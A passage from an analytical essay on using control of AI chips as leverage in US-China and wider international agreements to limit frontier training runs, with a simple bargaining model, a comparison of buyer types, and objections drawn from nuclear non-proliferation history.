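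China may also have less to give up than many Americans assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that American-linked sources promote nearly all of the claims that China is racing to superintelligence. The paper warns that China may still feel compelled to race if the idea becomes widely accepted. China could then ask for the least in exchange for restraint now, and for more with each American announcement of a race.

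Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a modest precedent for restraint without a trade. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. Brookings sees this as a possible model for the new AI dialogue, but lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the issues the governments still have to address. The nuclear statement also did not require either country to give up a technology it was about to build.

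### Whether a lead helps or hurts

Control of chips gives the United States more to offer when its lead over China is large. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending that lead to gain time and to increase American leverage in negotiations.

China Books Review's *Before parity* draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history and expects no credible talks on control until China has comparable capabilities. The Soviet Union did reject the Baruch Plan while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and it accepted limits on its missiles only after it roughly caught up. An earlier commentary in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation lets both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserves the balance of power.

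In the leverage model, a larger American lead raises v − a, the value of American chips over China's own, but it also raises c, because a freeze would lock China further behind. Near parity, China would lose less from a freeze but would also have less need of American chips. An agreement to trade chips for restraint therefore seems most likely when the American lead is moderate. It would probably have to let China narrow the gap in some area, such as civilian computing, while both countries limited their largest training runs.

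### Three kinds of buyer

| | Small state with no chip industry | Rich state building large data centres | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | Open-weight models and rented computing | Older American chips and a few Chinese ones | Its own chips, smuggled chips and whatever it can still rent |
| Value of what it gives up | Low | Low at first, higher as it gains chips and staff | Very high, unless the United States accepts limits too |
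| Would it believe a threat? | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Would it believe a promise? | In part | In part | Hardly |

A small state would probably agree not to train a leading model in exchange for compute. It has no plans to train one, so it would give up little, just as the United Arab Emirates gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium in 2009. It would believe a threat to cut off its supply because the suppliers would lose few sales by carrying it out. It might doubt that its modest order would arrive while larger customers were waiting, but certification by an international agency could strengthen its claim to delivery.

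Suppliers could usefully get help with enforcement from a state that has no leading AI developer of its own. The state could register its chips, ban their resale and check who rents them. Suppliers would have to offer more if the state earns money from foreign customers. Malaysia, for example, would give up income by turning away Chinese companies.

Rich states with large building plans depend more on the supplier and are more useful to it. Just Security wrote around the start of Trump's second term that his administration would have to choose whether to control American compute, spread it around the world or use it to secure diplomatic concessions. The administration has since combined all three. Just Security cited Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as examples of countries caught between the United States and China. Belfield expected these two countries to resent an agreement that limited their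 access to chips until they regulated advanced AI. That resentment would matter less if every buyer faced the same terms.

Chinese companies value American chips highly. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a press report that DeepSeek tried, at the Chinese government's insistence, to train a model on Huawei chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. The government evidently valued independence from American chips enough to accept worse ones for a time.

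The United States would lose less than before if it carried out a threat against China. According to Lawfare, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales for companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, which gave them reason to lobby against a cut-off. Now that Nvidia's shipments have halted, Chinese retaliation is a greater deterrent than lost sales. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the H200 decision partly to American fear of disrupted trade, and says the United States got little in return.

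American promises to China are much less credible than American threats. If China put p at 0.9 for the threats and q at 0.2 for the promises, the multiplier p + q − 1 would be only 0.1, and China would give up less than 10 in return for chips it valued at 100. Raising q to 0.6 would raise that limit to 50. Making promises more believable would therefore increase American bargaining power far more than another round of restrictions, which could add at most 0.1 to p.

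Some proposals for selling chips to China would leave the United States with little to withhold. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. That might be sensible for trade, but if the exported chips were no better than Chinese ones, v − a would come only from the extra quantity, and the offer could not secure much restraint.

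### Joining an agreement and staying in it

Chips can bring a state into an agreement more easily than they can keep it there. The case of a rich state shows this, with the following assumptions:

- It will receive an equal number of chips each year for five years, and the whole supply is worth 100 more to it than its best alternative.
- It puts the chance of a cut-off after refusal, p, at 0.6, because the supplier also wants its money and its friendship.
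- It puts the chance of supply after compliance, q, at 0.8.
- In return, it must admit inspectors and train no model above an agreed size. At signing this costs it 15, because it could not train such a model anyway.

Leverage at signing is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) × 100, or 40. This is well above the 15 the state would give up by keeping its promise, so it joins. After three years it has received 60% of its chips, and the supplier can withhold only the remaining deliveries, worth 40. Leverage has dropped to 0.4 × 40, or 16. The state now has the hardware and engineers to train a large model, so it might give up 20 by keeping the promise. In that case it would do better to break the promise, even though it signed in good faith and the supplier never changed its terms.

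Fast growth in compute would help keep the state in the agreement. If each year's delivery provided 2.5 times as much compute as the last, and its value grew in proportion, about 85% of the total value would still be undelivered after three years. Leverage would be 34, and the state would stay. If growth slowed, the supplier could get a similar effect by renewing the contract every year, so that the state always had several years of deliveries to lose.

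A more drastic solution is a chip that stops working, or slows down, unless it regularly receives a signed permit. Belfield lists this among the hardware features that later versions of the agreement could require. It would make chips more like reactor fuel, since the supplier could withhold the use of chips it had already delivered. In the example, the whole 100 would again be at stake. But the buyer would also have to trust the supplier with a switch that could shut down its data centres. If fear of a shutdown lowered q to 0.6, leverage would fall to 20, exactly the cost of compliance, and the buyer would have no reason to stay in the agreement.

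Belfield also describes splitting control of the permit, so that a large training run starts only when several parties approve it. Sharing control with the buyer or a neutral agency might keep q higher, because no single government could use the switch in an unrelated dispute. But shared control would lower p if any party could block a punishment, so starting a run and stopping one would probably need different rules.

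None of these measures lets a supplier take back a finished model, so inspectors would still have to detect a forbidden training run while it was under way. Singer calls the science of such verification "nascent". IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare for verification.

### Objections to a suppliers' agreement

Critics could fairly ask what right a few chip producers have to set rules for everyone. Belfield accepts that an agreement would invite the complaint made against the NPT, that it unfairly allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. The agreement might also leave out the country whose compliance matters most. The NPT had a similar weakness, since France and China did not join until 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect, but it still restrained other members in the meantime.

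That precedent is less comforting for AI. France and China did not hand out finished bombs while they were outside the treaty, but a Chinese company outside a chip agreement can publish a model for anyone to download. An agreement without China could still prevent compute havens and make smuggling harder, but it could do little to limit what AI its members' neighbours used.

An agreement between only the United States and China would cover the leading developers but would have its own legitimacy problem. García Herrero points out that the rest of the world, including Europe, has no part in their conversation. O'Keefe responds to the complaint of unfairness by proposing to share benefits with countries that would not otherwise get them. That would give outsiders a reason to join, but little influence over the rules unless the agency gave them votes.

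Another objection is that restricting compute makes countries pursue self-sufficiency faster. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own technology. Belfield replies that existing controls already create this incentive, so an agreement would add little to it. A conditional offer might even weaken the incentive, because a buyer that trusts the offer has less need for a domestic industry.

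This reply is fairly convincing for countries that have not started building a chip industry. It is weaker for China, which kept limiting imports after the United States allowed H200 sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls largely to the idea of governing AI through compute, and Singer links China's rejection of pacing to its fear of American containment. China would find it hard to see a chip agreement as anything but containment. Horowitz and Kahn's doubts about how long control of chips can last also apply here. But an agreement signed while the advantage exists could outlive it if members had come to value the inspections and the limits on their rivals.

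The suppliers might also refuse to accept the limits they set for others. Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and they still have their weapons. Belfield's agreement is stricter as written, because members could not use their own chips for training runs that were too risky under its safeguards. But a safe training run could still extend the American lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. It argues that this would reduce the risk of a preventive attack by a frightened rival.

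*Before parity* suggests a rule that would apply to whichever country was ahead. When a new model clearly surpassed the state of the art, its country would observe a waiting period so that others could prepare their defences. China would promise to do the same if one of its models overtook the American ones. China would give up nothing while it was behind, and would immediately gain some protection from American models. The United States would bear the early burden, but could supply chips on the condition that China accept inspections to show whether it was keeping its promise once it was ahead.
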